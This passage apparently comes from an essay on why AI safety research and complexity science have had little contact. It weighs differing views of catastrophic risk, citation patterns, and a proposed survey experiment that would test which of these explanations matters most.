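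Different beliefs about which catastrophe is likely explain more of the Singapore Consensus's priorities. Bengio and colleagues think a major biological attack with AI's help may be possible within months or years. They also report that new AI models abruptly raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000%. Someone who thinks an attack could come that soon has good reason to test models for dangerous skills before studying how institutions weaken over decades. Their summary for policymakers covers seven subject areas, from cyberattacks to mental health, and none is mainly about cascades. They discuss gradual loss of control in the main text but not in the summary.

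This explanation fits the textbook less well. Grey and Segerie give systemic risk as much space as misalignment and take its worst outcomes seriously, but they use no complexity methods to study it. The two Santa Fe meetings, meanwhile, were about human agency, institutions and economic disruption. Complexity scientists with those interests may have little reason to work on deceptive models, whatever they think of alignment research.

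Separate venues explain who gets cited better than they explain which ideas get used. Steinhardt, Hendrycks and Critch, all AI researchers, wrote three of the four sources that Grey and Segerie cite for emergence and agent-agnosticism, so students learn about complexity largely from people in their own field. But the separation is far from complete. Hendrycks, who has argued for complexity science since 2022, contributed to the Singapore Consensus. Bengio and colleagues also cite Noam Kolt's work on making AI systems follow the law, though their main report does not draw on his paper about complex systems. At least some of the people involved therefore knew of both Kolt and complexity science.

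Different priorities and a shortage of tested methods therefore seem more important than a lack of contact, though the evidence for this ranking is thin. Researchers could test the ranking by showing AI safety staff a short description of a method for predicting how groups of agents behave and asking whether they would spend a month trying it. Some versions would credit the method to complexity scientists and others to alignment researchers, and some would report a successful test. If the test result made the largest difference to the answers, doubt about the methods would be the main obstacle. If the credited field did, its reputation or its distance from AI safety would matter more. If neither mattered and most people declined, they probably consider other dangers more urgent.
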